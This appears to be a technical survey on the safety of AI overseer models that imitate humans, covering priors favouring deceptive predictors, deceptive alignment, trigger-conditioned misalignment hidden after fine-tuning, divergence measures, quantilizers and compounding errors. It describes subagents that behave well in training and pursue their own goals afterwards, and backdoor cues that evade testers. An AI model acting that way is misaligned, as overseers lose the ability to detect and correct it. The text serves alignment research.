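$$\frac{P(\text{agent} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{data})} = 2^{K_h - K_a} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{honest})}$$

Cohen's reply to Krueger assumed that a superhuman planner would predict human behaviour badly, making the last fraction tiny. But if an agent deliberately predicts well, the fraction is close to 1 and the data can't remove the agent's prior advantage. If the honest model is 100 bits longer, the odds in favour of the agent are about $10^{30}$ to 1.

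One objection was that length may be the wrong measure. Methods of searching for good answers are often short to write down but slow to run, so limits on a network's computing power might make honest models more likely after all. Kosoy doubted this, because an agent would add little to the huge amount of computation already needed to emulate a brain. She accepted that her argument probably did not yet apply to the language models of the time. Others in the discussion noted that it was much easier to get those models to solve problems by having them imitate a human problem solver than by giving them text they could predict only by finding the solution, which suggests that their problem solving came from imitation rather than the reverse.

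### An agent that waits for training to end

Hubinger and four colleagues described deceptive alignment in a 2019 paper. Cohen and Hutter restate the idea for imitators by comparing two networks. One simulates how a person might behave and outputs the result. The other contains a subagent, a part with its own goal. The subagent believes that it runs on a computer on Earth, that training will alter it whenever the network's output differs from the human's, and that its output will affect the world after training. To keep its goal intact, it makes the network imitate well during training, and it pursues the goal afterwards. The two networks fit the training data equally well. Hubinger and his colleagues said only that training might produce a deceptive network.

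Cohen and Hutter object that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, though Hubinger says its argument covers all machine learning. Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the subagent would hold these beliefs, because during training its choices affect a single short computation and it has no need to believe in a world that continues after the next adjustment to the network.

Their most detailed objection is that the subagent would be unlikely to survive training. Even a deceptive network must contain a part that works out what the human would do. During training, the subagent's only useful contribution is to approve that part's answer every time, and "a rock could do that". Training should therefore replace the subagent with a fixed "yes" or put its parameters to better use. The subagent should also disappear if it shares parameters with the part that imitates. Similarly, a network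 that can name the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording will gradually lose the second skill if training continues with pictures alone.

Cohen and Hutter say that this is not a knockdown argument, because it depends on the design of the network. The objection about beliefs looks weaker for language models, because they learn from text that includes descriptions of how developers train and release language models, so a subagent wouldn't have to deduce its situation from scratch. As for survival, when two networks behave identically in training, which one training produces depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a training process to favour some solutions over others. *How likely are malign priors over objectives* quotes a passage that makes this point and adds that researchers understand these biases poorly. Cohen and Hutter give a plausible account of which network training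 favours, but they haven't measured it.

### How many checks expose one bad predictor?

Developers could also look for unfaithful predictors by comparing predictions with what real people do. In their 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a scheme in which developers train a million diverse predictors, hoping that at least one is faithful. When the predictors disagree enough, the developers ask a real person and place less trust in the predictors that assigned a low probability to the person's answer.

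Yudkowsky imagined using the predictors to run a huge bureaucracy of imitated people who exchange a quadrillion messages. He assumed that an attacker could corrupt the outcome by tampering with a billion of them, or one in a million. An unfaithful predictor then only has to move a millionth of its probability from real messages to fake ones. Each check against a real person multiplies its odds, relative to a faithful predictor, by 0.999999. After a million checks the odds have fallen to

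$$0.999999^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

Seven million checks bring the odds against the bad predictor to about 1,000 to 1. Yudkowsky doubled this to 14 million because, among a million bad predictors, some could build up a 1,000-to-1 lead through lucky bets. He thought developers might need that many checks for each bad predictor, but he wasn't sure. Each check takes a person a full day, so 14 million would take one person about 38,000 years.

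Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a fixed number of checks per bad predictor would be enough, regardless of the problem's size. He called this a tricky mathematical problem and gave no solution. He had also become pessimistic about the scheme as a whole, partly because he thought a million predictors were too few.

How easily a predictor is caught depends on how often it lies. If it assigned a 50% probability to a fake message each time someone checked, the odds against it would reach about 1,000 to 1 after ten checks. Yudkowsky's predictor is hard to catch because it rarely lies, and rare lies are enough because the bureaucracy sends so many messages. An overseer model that makes a few thousand decisions a year would have far fewer chances to lie.

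### Hidden behaviour after fine-tuning

Recent experiments have tested whether fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) can create bad behaviour or leave it undetected by ordinary tests. These are simpler problems than a scheming subagent.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, showed that harmless data can make a model misaligned. They fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 answers that were appropriate in context, such as advice on choosing farm animals by sex. They then asked the models 1,000 questions from an area where the same kind of answer would be wrong, such as hiring, and had another model judge the answers.

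| Area tested | Harmless training data | Bad answers before | Bad answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | Choosing farm animals by sex | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | Keeping and sharing research data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety | Descriptions of risky acts by animals or soldiers | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

On a standard set of questions about general misbehaviour, no fine-tuned model gave bad answers more than 2% of the time. In the privacy experiment, mixing in up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help. Fifty good examples from the affected area brought the rate back to where it started, but a developer can only add them after identifying that area.

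A language model wrote most of the training data, so the researchers repeated the test with 391 examples from Dolly, a dataset written by people. In each example, the answer compared several options and picked out the preferred ones. One question was which vehicles to avoid if you didn't want to risk a flat tyre. Models trained on these 391 examples gave more unfair answers about groups of people than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

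None of this requires a hidden goal. The models had learned a pattern and applied it too widely. They had not acquired a general tendency to give harmful answers, since the internal directions associated with bad answers in the three areas were almost unrelated. This could still be serious in an overseer model. A model could match a livestock adviser on every recorded answer and then recommend hiring by sex, which the adviser would never do.

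Harmless training can also fail to remove existing bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated topics too. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Its rate of bad answers to standard questions fell almost to zero, but the rate was 0.41% when a prompt told it to format its answers like computer code. The original GPT-4o gave none under the same prompt.

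This result complicates Cohen and Hutter's claim that training should gradually remove a subagent. Their subagent is active throughout training because it has to approve each answer. A behaviour that appears only after a coding cue may stay inactive during ordinary conversation, so the new examples may do little to change it. However, Dubiński and colleagues found no sign of a plan to survive training, and the bad behaviour became much rarer. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for agents that use software tools. Further fine-tuning sometimes erased a planted behaviour and sometimes removed only part of it, left it intact or redirected it.

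Mixing good and bad examples in one dataset hid the problem more thoroughly. When 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless conversation, Dubiński and colleagues got bad answers from GPT-4o 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt and less than 0.4% of the time without it. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no bad answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were bad. A tester who didn't know about the recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

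## Which measure of closeness carries safety over?

An overseer model can be very close to a person on one measure of fidelity and infinitely far on another. The measures disagree most about rare, harmful actions, which matter most for safety.

Suppose a woman operates a chemical plant. At every decision she could open a valve that releases toxic gas, but she never does. An imitator opens the valve with a probability of one in a million each time. How close is the imitator to the operator?

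### Four measures

Let $H(a)$ be the probability that the human takes action $a$ in a given situation, and $M(a)$ the probability that the model takes it. Average agreement is the chance that the two pick the same action when each picks independently, averaged over situations if there are several:

$$\text{agreement} = \sum_a H(a)\,M(a)$$

The operator and her imitator agree 99.9999% of the time. Agreement is an awkward measure of closeness for people whose answers vary, because even a perfect copy will sometimes answer differently and score below 100%, as in Yudkowsky's example of the occasional remark.

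Total variation distance doesn't have this problem, since it is zero for a perfect copy and only for a perfect copy:

$$\text{TV}(H,M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |H(a)-M(a)|$$

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the human and the model give to any event. If the distance is 1%, the model has at most a 1% chance of doing something the human never does. In the valve example, the distance is 0.000001.

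KL divergence compares the two probabilities by dividing one by the other, and the result depends on the order:

$$\text{KL}(H\,\|\,M) = \sum_a H(a)\ln\frac{H(a)}{M(a)} \qquad\qquad \text{KL}(M\,\|\,H) = \sum_a M(a)\ln\frac{M(a)}{H(a)}$$

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains KL divergence as an amount of evidence. Someone watching the plant's controls, without knowing whether the human or the model is in charge, gets some evidence from each decision. KL(H‖M) is the average evidence per decision that the human is in charge when she is, and KL(M‖H) is the average evidence per decision that the model is in charge when it is.

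When the operator leaves the valve shut, an observer learns almost nothing about who is in charge, because the model nearly always leaves it shut too. KL(H‖M) is about 0.000001 nats. Even after a million such decisions, the odds that the operator is in charge have risen only to about 2.7 to 1. But if the valve opens once, the observer can be certain that she is not. That certainty counts as infinite evidence, so KL(M‖H) is infinite, however rarely the model opens the valve.

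### A million decisions

If the imitator's decisions are independent, the chance that it opens the valve at least once in a million decisions is

$$1-(1-0.000001)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

At a million decisions a day, there is a 63% chance of a gas leak on the first day. To keep that risk below 1%, a developer relying on total variation would need a distance of about one in a hundred million per decision. An imitator that close is hard to imagine, because total variation counts harmless differences as well as dangerous ones. A model that checks a gauge slightly more often than the operator does would exceed the limit.

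KL(M‖H) looks like a better choice, since it is the only one of the measures that isn't tiny or near-perfect here. But it is infinite only because the operator's own probability is exactly zero. Suppose that she opens the valve by accident once in a billion decisions:

| Measure | Human never opens the valve | Human opens it once in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
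| Total variation | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| KL(H‖M) | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| KL(M‖H) | infinite | 0.000006 |
| Largest value of M(a)/H(a) | infinite | 1,000 |

The imitator is now a thousand times as likely as the operator to release the gas, but both KL divergences are only a few millionths. Only the ratio in the last row shows the danger. Safety carries over only if there is a limit on how much more likely the model is than the operator to cause rare bad events.

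Suppose the model never takes any action more than $k$ times as often as the human would, so that $M(a) \le k\,H(a)$ for every $a$. Summing these inequalities gives the same limit for any group of actions, even one that nobody can describe or detect. This is a weaker form of the protection that Yudkowsky saw in exact imitation. If $k$ is 10 and a programmer would hide a transmitter in at most one program in a billion, the imitator hides one in at most one program in 100 million. The limit still allows ordinary differences, so with $k = 2$ the model could check the gauge twice as often as the operator.

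A limit on every action is stricter than safety requires. An imitator that makes a spelling mistake its human would never make has an infinite $k$, even if the mistake is harmless. A limit on only dangerous actions would be easier to satisfy, but someone would have to list those actions.

### What ordinary training controls

Training usually penalizes an imitator by $-\ln M(a)$ for each action $a$ that the human took. The average penalty equals KL(H‖M) plus a term for the human's unpredictability, which training can't change. Training therefore reduces KL(H‖M), one of the measures that the valve barely affects.

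The penalty is large when a model gives almost no probability to something the human does, but small when it gives a little probability to something she never does. The second penalty depends only on how much probability the model has taken away from her real actions, and in the valve example it is a millionth of a nat per decision. Neural networks also tend to leave some probability on everything, because the function that turns their scores into probabilities never outputs exactly zero. Developers can discard unlikely outputs when they sample from the model, but a harmful answer can consist entirely of likely words.

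Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, proved results about the ratio that this training controls, $H(a)/M(a)$, with the training data in the human's place. They measured how often the data contain a response at least $N$ times as likely under the data distribution as under the model. Training tends to make such cases rare. This helps a developer who plans to draw many answers from the model and keep the best, because the model is then unlikely to miss the good ones. However, inherited safety depends on the inverse ratio, $M(a)/H(a)$, and a model that covers everything a person would do can also do things she never would.

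Chen and colleagues' experiments also show that an average is a poor guide to extremes. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the ratio. When they trained models on a graph reasoning task, this average fell steadily, but the number of badly covered responses sometimes rose.

### Close to the imitator, far from the human

Developers often use an imitator to restrain an agent trained to earn reward. They penalise the agent for straying from the imitator, usually as measured by the divergence KL(agent‖imitator). They hope that an agent close to the imitator will also be close to the human.

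With physical distances this would work. If a shop is within a mile of a station and the station is within a mile of a school, the shop is within two miles of the school. Mathematicians call this rule the triangle inequality, and KL divergence doesn't obey it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any positive number $\varepsilon$, however small, all of the following can be true at once:

$$\text{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{imitator}) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{imitator}) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{human}) = \infty$$

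The proof needs only two actions, one safe and one dangerous. Let the human always take the safe one. Let the imitator take the dangerous one with probability $p$, the smaller of $\varepsilon/2$ and 1/2, and let the agent behave exactly like the imitator. The divergence between agent and imitator is then zero, and the divergence from human to imitator is $-\ln(1-p)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. But the divergence from agent to human is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes the dangerous action and the human never does. The valve example is this case with $\varepsilon$ equal to two in a million.

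The agent in the proof isn't trying to exploit the imitator. An agent that gains by opening the valve can open it 1% of the time while diverging from the imitator by only about 0.08 nats, or every time with a divergence of $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or 13.8 nats. If the developer could measure the agent's divergence from the operator herself, no finite limit would let it open the valve even once in a trillion decisions. The paper's main theorem and an experiment with the language model Mixtral suggest that capable agents do find ways to exploit an imitator like this.

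### Why total variation is a poor constraint

Cohen and colleagues show that total variation is a poor alternative constraint, even with a perfect imitator. It does obey the triangle inequality, so an agent within 1% of an imitator that is within 1% of the human must be within 2% of the human.

They consider an agent that maximises its estimated value while staying within a fixed total variation distance of a reference behaviour, called the base policy. Their theorem states that the only actions the agent takes more often than the base policy are those with the highest estimated value. If the agent took a lower-valued action more often than the base policy does, it could move a little probability from that action to a best one. The distance would not grow, because the gap between the agent's and the base policy's probabilities would shrink on the lower-valued action by at least as much as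 it could widen on the best one. The agent's estimated value would rise, so it could not already have been maximising that value.

The agent therefore uses its whole allowance on whatever scores highest. If a faulty sensor gives opening the gas valve the highest score, and a developer allows the agent a distance of 1% from the operator at each decision, the agent moves 1% of its probability from lower-scoring actions to opening the valve. The operator never opens the valve, but after 100 independent decisions the agent has a 63% chance of having done so. The behavior the theorem describes is harmless if the sensor works and the score reflects what people want, but the constraint is meant for cases where one of those conditions fails.

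KL(agent‖base) does better because raising an action's probability adds more divergence the less likely the action was under the base policy. An action that is impossible under the base policy stays impossible at any finite divergence. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL divergence for this reason. The protection is weaker for actions that are merely rare. If the operator opens the valve once in a billion decisions, an agent can open it once in a hundred while diverging from her by about 0.15 nats.

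### Quantilizers and the ratio bound

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent that limits the ratio directly, which she called a quantilizer and presented at a workshop in 2016. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the agent starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a human would take each one. It ranks the actions by their expected usefulness, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one at random in proportion to their original probabilities. With $q = 1$, it imitates the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches an agent that always picks the most useful action it can find.

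In MIRI's example, an AI must reduce cancer rates and could do so by causing more deaths from another disease. An ordinary maximiser might choose this plan if its goal didn't mention the other disease. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, as long as the base distribution rarely includes such plans.

The limit follows from how the agent samples. When it discards the lower-ranked actions, the remaining ones have a total probability of $q$, so it has to multiply their probabilities by $1/q$ to make them add up to 1. If $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$, and the base distribution is an imitator $M$, then

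$$Q(a) \le \frac{M(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ does, which is never negative and which nobody needs to know. Multiplying by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the imitator's. If the imitator also never takes any action more than $k$ times as often as the human, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a M(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{k}{q}\sum_a H(a)\,c(a)$$

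So selection multiplies the human's expected harm by at most $1/q$, and imperfect imitation by at most $k$. Suppose that the human causes a disaster once in a billion decisions, which gives her a 0.1% chance of causing at least one in a million independent decisions. The worst cases for a quantilizer are:

| k | q | Highest risk per decision | Highest risk over a million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
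| 1 (perfect imitator) | 0.1 | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 in 50 million | 2% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 in 5 million | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | almost 100% |

The last row shows the valve example, in which the operator opens the valve once in a billion decisions and the imitator opens it once in a million. The quantilizer reaches this worst case if a faulty score puts opening the valve in the top 1% of actions. If that action ranks lower, the quantilizer never takes it.

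No other selection method has a higher expected score with the same guarantee, because any agent that takes some action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution will break the guarantee if that action is the only harmful one.

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on hidden effects being harmful or neutral, as Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. But a person's ordinary decisions may also do good that the score leaves out, and a quantilizer can lose that good while multiplying the hidden harm. Carey proves that if hidden harm and hidden good can both be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

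He also tested quantilizers that learned from human play in three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In a pinball game, for instance, an agent could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise the scores exploited them in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better by the true measure. The strictest quantilizer, with $q = 0.01$, clearly beat plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task that the guarantee covered. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to an ideal quantilizer, whereas his learned the human's behaviour from samples and reproduced it only approximately.

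### Why k is hard to know

Developers can easily calculate a model's probability for an answer, but not a person's, because they see only what she decided. Chen and colleagues make the same point about training data, saying that nobody can in general estimate the divergence or the ratio when the data's true distribution is unknown. Asking the person about the same case again doesn't help much, since she remembers it.

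The problem is worst for the actions that matter most. If the imitator opens the valve once in a million decisions, a developer who wants to show that $k$ is at most 10 must show that the operator opens it at least once in ten million. At that rate, he would have to watch about ten million decisions to expect to see her open it once. If he never sees her open it, her true rate could be one in ten million, making $k$ equal to 10, or zero, making $k$ infinite. Proving that the model is nearly as careful as the human therefore gets harder as the human gets more careful. Carey states the extreme case as a theorem: if an agent might take any action that the demonstrator never takes, there is no limit to the harm it could do.

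The developer could instead sample the imitator many times and count the disasters. Three million samples without a disaster would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million. But counting only works for harms that someone can recognise, such as a gas leak, and a ratio bound was attractive because it also covers harms that nobody can recognise.

Engineers already use ratio limits where the reference is a machine. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) begin with a safe policy whose past harms are on record. They cap a new policy's probabilities at β times those of the safe one. To choose β, they start with the most cautious cap and loosen it, reweighting the recorded harms to estimate how much harm the new policy would do under each cap, and stop before the estimate exceeds the user's risk tolerance. They tested the method on tasks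 including the design of biological molecules, where a moderate cap sometimes improved the results because the system wasted fewer attempts on molecules that could not be made.

But Prinster and colleagues' method requires calculating the safe policy's probabilities, which is impossible when that policy is a human. An imitator could serve as the safe policy instead, and the method would then measure the imitator's risk from its own record without assuming anything about $k$. This works only if the harm appears in that record, and a thousand harmless decisions can't establish that the risk is below one in a million. Another approach is to keep $k$ low by design. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that is designed to underestimate the probability of each action and leaves the remaining decisions to the human.

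Even a small $k$ for single decisions can be misleading, because the ratios multiply across decisions. If a model is 10% likelier than a person to choose each word of a particular 500-word answer, it is about $5 \times 10^{20}$ times as likely to write the whole answer. Most such answers are harmless, but some harms require a whole series of decisions. Suppose a fraud works only if a bank approves 20 transfers in a row, and a human reviewer independently approves each with a probability of one half. She approves all 20 about once in a million attempts, while a model with $k = 2$ could approve all 20 every time. If each bad transfer lost only its own sum of money, the expected total loss would at most double. That limit does not hold when the harm comes from the combination of approvals. MIRI reports that Taylor's ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games.

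## How do small errors grow when the model's judgments shape what it sees next?

Suppose an overseer model reviews one proposed change to each of 100 unrelated programs, and disagrees with the human reviewer on 0.1% of such cases. On average, it makes 0.1 wrong judgments. The expected number of errors is proportional to the number of cases, so if the model reviews twice as many changes, it makes 0.2 wrong judgments on average.

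Now suppose that all 100 changes are to the same program, one after another. If the model approves a bad change early on, the coding agent builds on it, and the model next reviews a program containing a change that the human would have rejected. The training data contain no examples of her reviewing such a program. The 0.1% error rate applies only to cases that arise when she makes the decisions, and the model may do far worse on others.

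*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from self-driving cars. A driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking a moment later, so on recorded drives a model can predict her actions almost every time by repeating the last one. But on the road, if the model brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking because it repeats its own last action.

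### How the cost reaches T²ε

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let $T$ be the number of decisions and $\varepsilon$ the model's average error rate on the cases the human meets when she decides. Each decision costs between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the model meets the same cases as the human, so its chance of ever leaving her path is at most $T\varepsilon$. After that it may get every decision wrong, at a cost of at most $T$. Therefore

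$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 decisions, the model has at most a 10% chance of leaving the human's path, and the bound is 10 wrong judgments, compared with 0.1 if its errors didn't affect what it saw next. With 200 decisions, the bound is 40. At 1,000 decisions, it equals $T$, the number of decisions, and becomes useless because a run can't contain more wrong judgments than decisions.

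The cost reaches 10 only if the mistakes come at the very start, for example if the model has a 10% error rate on the first decision and none on the other 99. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, describe the case where the risk is the same at every decision. The first mistake then comes at decision $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ decisions, including that one:

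$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.001 \times 0.999^{\,t-1} \times (101-t) \approx 4.9$$

This is about half the bound, but still almost 50 times the cost of reviewing unrelated programs.

### Can a better learner avoid the growth?

The bound takes the error rate as given, so it leaves open whether a cleverer way of learning could escape it. In fact, Rajaraman and colleagues noticed that plain imitation learns Ross and Bagnell's own worst-case example perfectly from a single demonstration. They then proved a stronger result. For any learning method there is some environment where the expected cost is at least of the order of

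$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of possible situations and $N$ the number of demonstrations. In situations that the demonstrations missed, the learner knows neither what the human would do nor what each action leads to. It has to guess, and a wrong guess is permanent. The result holds even if the learner can practise in the environment and ask the human what to do in each situation it reaches.

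Errors can grow more slowly if the learner is given information about how the environment responds to its actions. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that this information reduces the growth from $T^2$ to $T^{3/2}$, and that no method can reduce it further in general. Making a task ten times as long then multiplies the error by about 32 instead of 100. The improvement comes from planning how to recover from errors. For example, a driving model can return a car to the road if it can predict how steering moves the car. An overseer model would need information about how the coding agent will react to each verdict, which developers can only estimate.

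### Asking about the cases the model reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed DAgger ("dataset aggregation") in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Developers first train a model on the human's own runs. The model then runs by itself, and the human labels each situation it reaches with what she would have done there. Developers add these labels to the old data, train a new model on everything, and repeat. In the review example, the human would see the program after a bad approval and might ask the agent to undo the change. The next model can learn to do the same from her label.

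If $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the cases the model itself reaches, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the human makes every later decision. If she can always repair a bad approval at a cost of at most 5, the bound for 100 decisions is 0.5. If she can't repair it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is 10 again. This is why asking questions doesn't help in the worst case that Rajaraman and colleagues constructed, where mistakes are permanent.

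The human's records may also be enough if they are varied. Spencer and colleagues consider a model that reaches no situation more than $C$ times as often as the human does, the ratio limit of quantilizers applied to situations instead of actions. The bound for plain imitation is then $CuT\varepsilon$. With an accurate simulator of the environment, their method removes the factor $C$ without asking the human anything new. But if she never visits some of the situations and the model can't represent her policy exactly, they say quadratic growth is inevitable unless someone asks her.

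The table uses an error rate of 0.1% throughout, measured on the model's own cases for DAgger and on the human's cases for the other methods.

| Situation | Bound | 100 decisions | 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated cases | Tε | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| DAgger, mistakes cost at most 5 | uTε | 0.5 | 1 |
| Plain imitation, C = 10, mistakes cost at most 5 | CuTε | 5 | 10 |
| Plain imitation, mistakes can be permanent | T²ε | 10 | 40 |

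### When plain imitation is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation often avoids quadratic growth in errors. They analyzed the usual training penalty, $-\ln M(a)$, over whole runs instead of single decisions. Training on $n$ recorded runs limits the chance that the model departs from the human anywhere in a run to roughly a constant divided by $n$. The constant depends on how many different policies the model could represent, but not necessarily on the length of the run. A longer run gives the model more chances to go wrong, but each recording also contains more examples to learn from.

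Suppose the limit is 10% for runs of 100 decisions. If developers record the same number of runs with 200 decisions each, the limit stays at 10%, so the error rate per decision falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. The formula $T^2\varepsilon$ is still correct, but it gives 20 instead of the 40 it would give if the error rate per decision had stayed at 0.1%.

This result holds when the human always gives the same answer to the same case, the model uses the same parameters at every step, and the model can represent her policy exactly. It doesn't contradict the earlier lower bound, which applies when the human can follow a separate rule at each step. Foster and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with trained networks as the experts, and found that longer runs did not make the imitators worse.

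This theory is harder to apply to human overseers because their answers vary. Foster and colleagues proved that, for such experts, the number of recorded runs needed to learn anything useful can grow with $T^2$, although it grows more slowly when mistakes are easy to repair. Realizability is also doubtful for networks far smaller than a brain. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) report in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that, without realizability, ordinary training can produce a model whose error over a whole sequence is about $T$ times that of the best model available. They prove that no training objective that adds up a separate penalty for each step can avoid this in general. Other methods can, but they require an impractical amount of computation.

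Foster and colleagues also concluded that asking the human questions has no general advantage over recording her. However, they measured her effort in whole runs, while an overseer is more likely to answer questions about single decisions. Li and Zhang (2024) measure effort per decision in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*. Their version of DAgger runs the current model, randomly picks one of the situations it reached, and asks the expert about it. They prove that this beats plain imitation when mistakes are easy to recover from and answering a question takes little more effort than recording a decision. On several simulated robot tasks, it matched or beat plain imitation with half as many labels. Christiano's counterfactual loop also asks a human about randomly chosen decisions from the model's own run, so these results are some evidence in its favour.

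### Exponential growth

A model can often match a human exactly when choosing between "approve" and "reject", but it is almost always slightly off when setting a continuous value such as a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors in the continuous case can grow exponentially with the length of the run. If an error grew by 10% at each step, for example, it would be about 14,000 times its original size after 100 steps and 190 million times after 200.

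Small errors can grow even in a stable system, where small disturbances fade by themselves. The proof uses two systems that the model can't distinguish using the demonstrations alone. Each has an expert whose corrections keep that system steady but would destabilise the other, so a model that copies the corrections destabilises one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands caused larger errors at first, but they didn't build up, and sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy.

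The result covers models whose actions depend smoothly on the current state, with at most random noise that doesn't depend on the state. Robot builders often use models that instead choose a short sequence of actions and carry it out before observing the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) proves that this prevents errors from growing exponentially in stable systems. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues) instead adds simple controllers that pull the robot back towards the demonstrated path.

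If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in errors, so the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues showed that adding random noise to the expert's actions is enough. The noise pushes her slightly off course, so the recordings include her corrections. Developers could do something similar with a code reviewer by planting bad changes in a copy of the program and recording her responses.

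An overseer model that only approves or rejects should avoid this kind of error growth. A reward model is less clearly safe from it, because its scores are continuous. A slightly wrong score slightly changes the system in training, which changes the outputs the reward model scores next. Whether such errors grow or fade depends on the training process, and the robotics results don't show which will happen.

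### Drift in language models

Language models can drift even when nothing in their environment changes, because they read their own earlier answers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models with a list of words and a number for each. At every turn, they received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would take 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

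The researchers then edited the conversation history to include more or fewer wrong answers. The more errors a model saw in its history, the less accurate it was at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. Accuracy also fell somewhat with a flawless history, so the length of the conversation was part of the problem. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reasoned before answering. One of these models, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

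Reasoning may help less with judgments than with sums, which are easy to check. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some trials, the researchers added a note that described the text as a revision and included a score from an earlier review, which they had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points, while Llama-3.3-70B barely changed. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the note reduced the effect on scores in the case they tested.

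On company data with human labels, a note with a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and changed about 10% of correct judgments to the wrong label. Anchoring this strong need not cause quadratic growth. If each review repeats the last one's error 48% of the time and otherwise corrects it, an error lasts

$$\frac{1}{1-0.48} \approx 1.9$$

reviews on average, so the total number of errors roughly doubles. It would grow faster if a longer record of errors made each repetition more likely, as in the sums. Kapetanovic and colleagues showed the judges only one earlier score at a time, so their experiment can't rule this out.

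Developers can hide earlier verdicts from a judge, but they can't hide the effects of those verdicts on the program it is judging. Regular checks can help with those. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes that an occasional check by a perfectly reliable verifier can reset the drift in some tasks. If a human restores the program to an acceptable state after every ten changes, a run of 100 becomes ten runs of ten, and the bound falls from 10 wrong judgments to

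$$10 \times 10^2 \times 0.001 = 1$$

### Harm without a limit, and no way to start again

The theorems about $T^2\varepsilon$ assume that no decision causes a loss greater than 1. This is reasonable for a grader whose wrong verdict wastes a little training time. But a deployed overseer model might approve a command that deletes a hospital's only copy of its records, and slowing the growth of errors helps little if the first one can do that much harm. If the worst outcome of a run has loss $L$, a 10% chance that the model departs from the human's decisions during the run allows an expected loss of up to $0.1L$.

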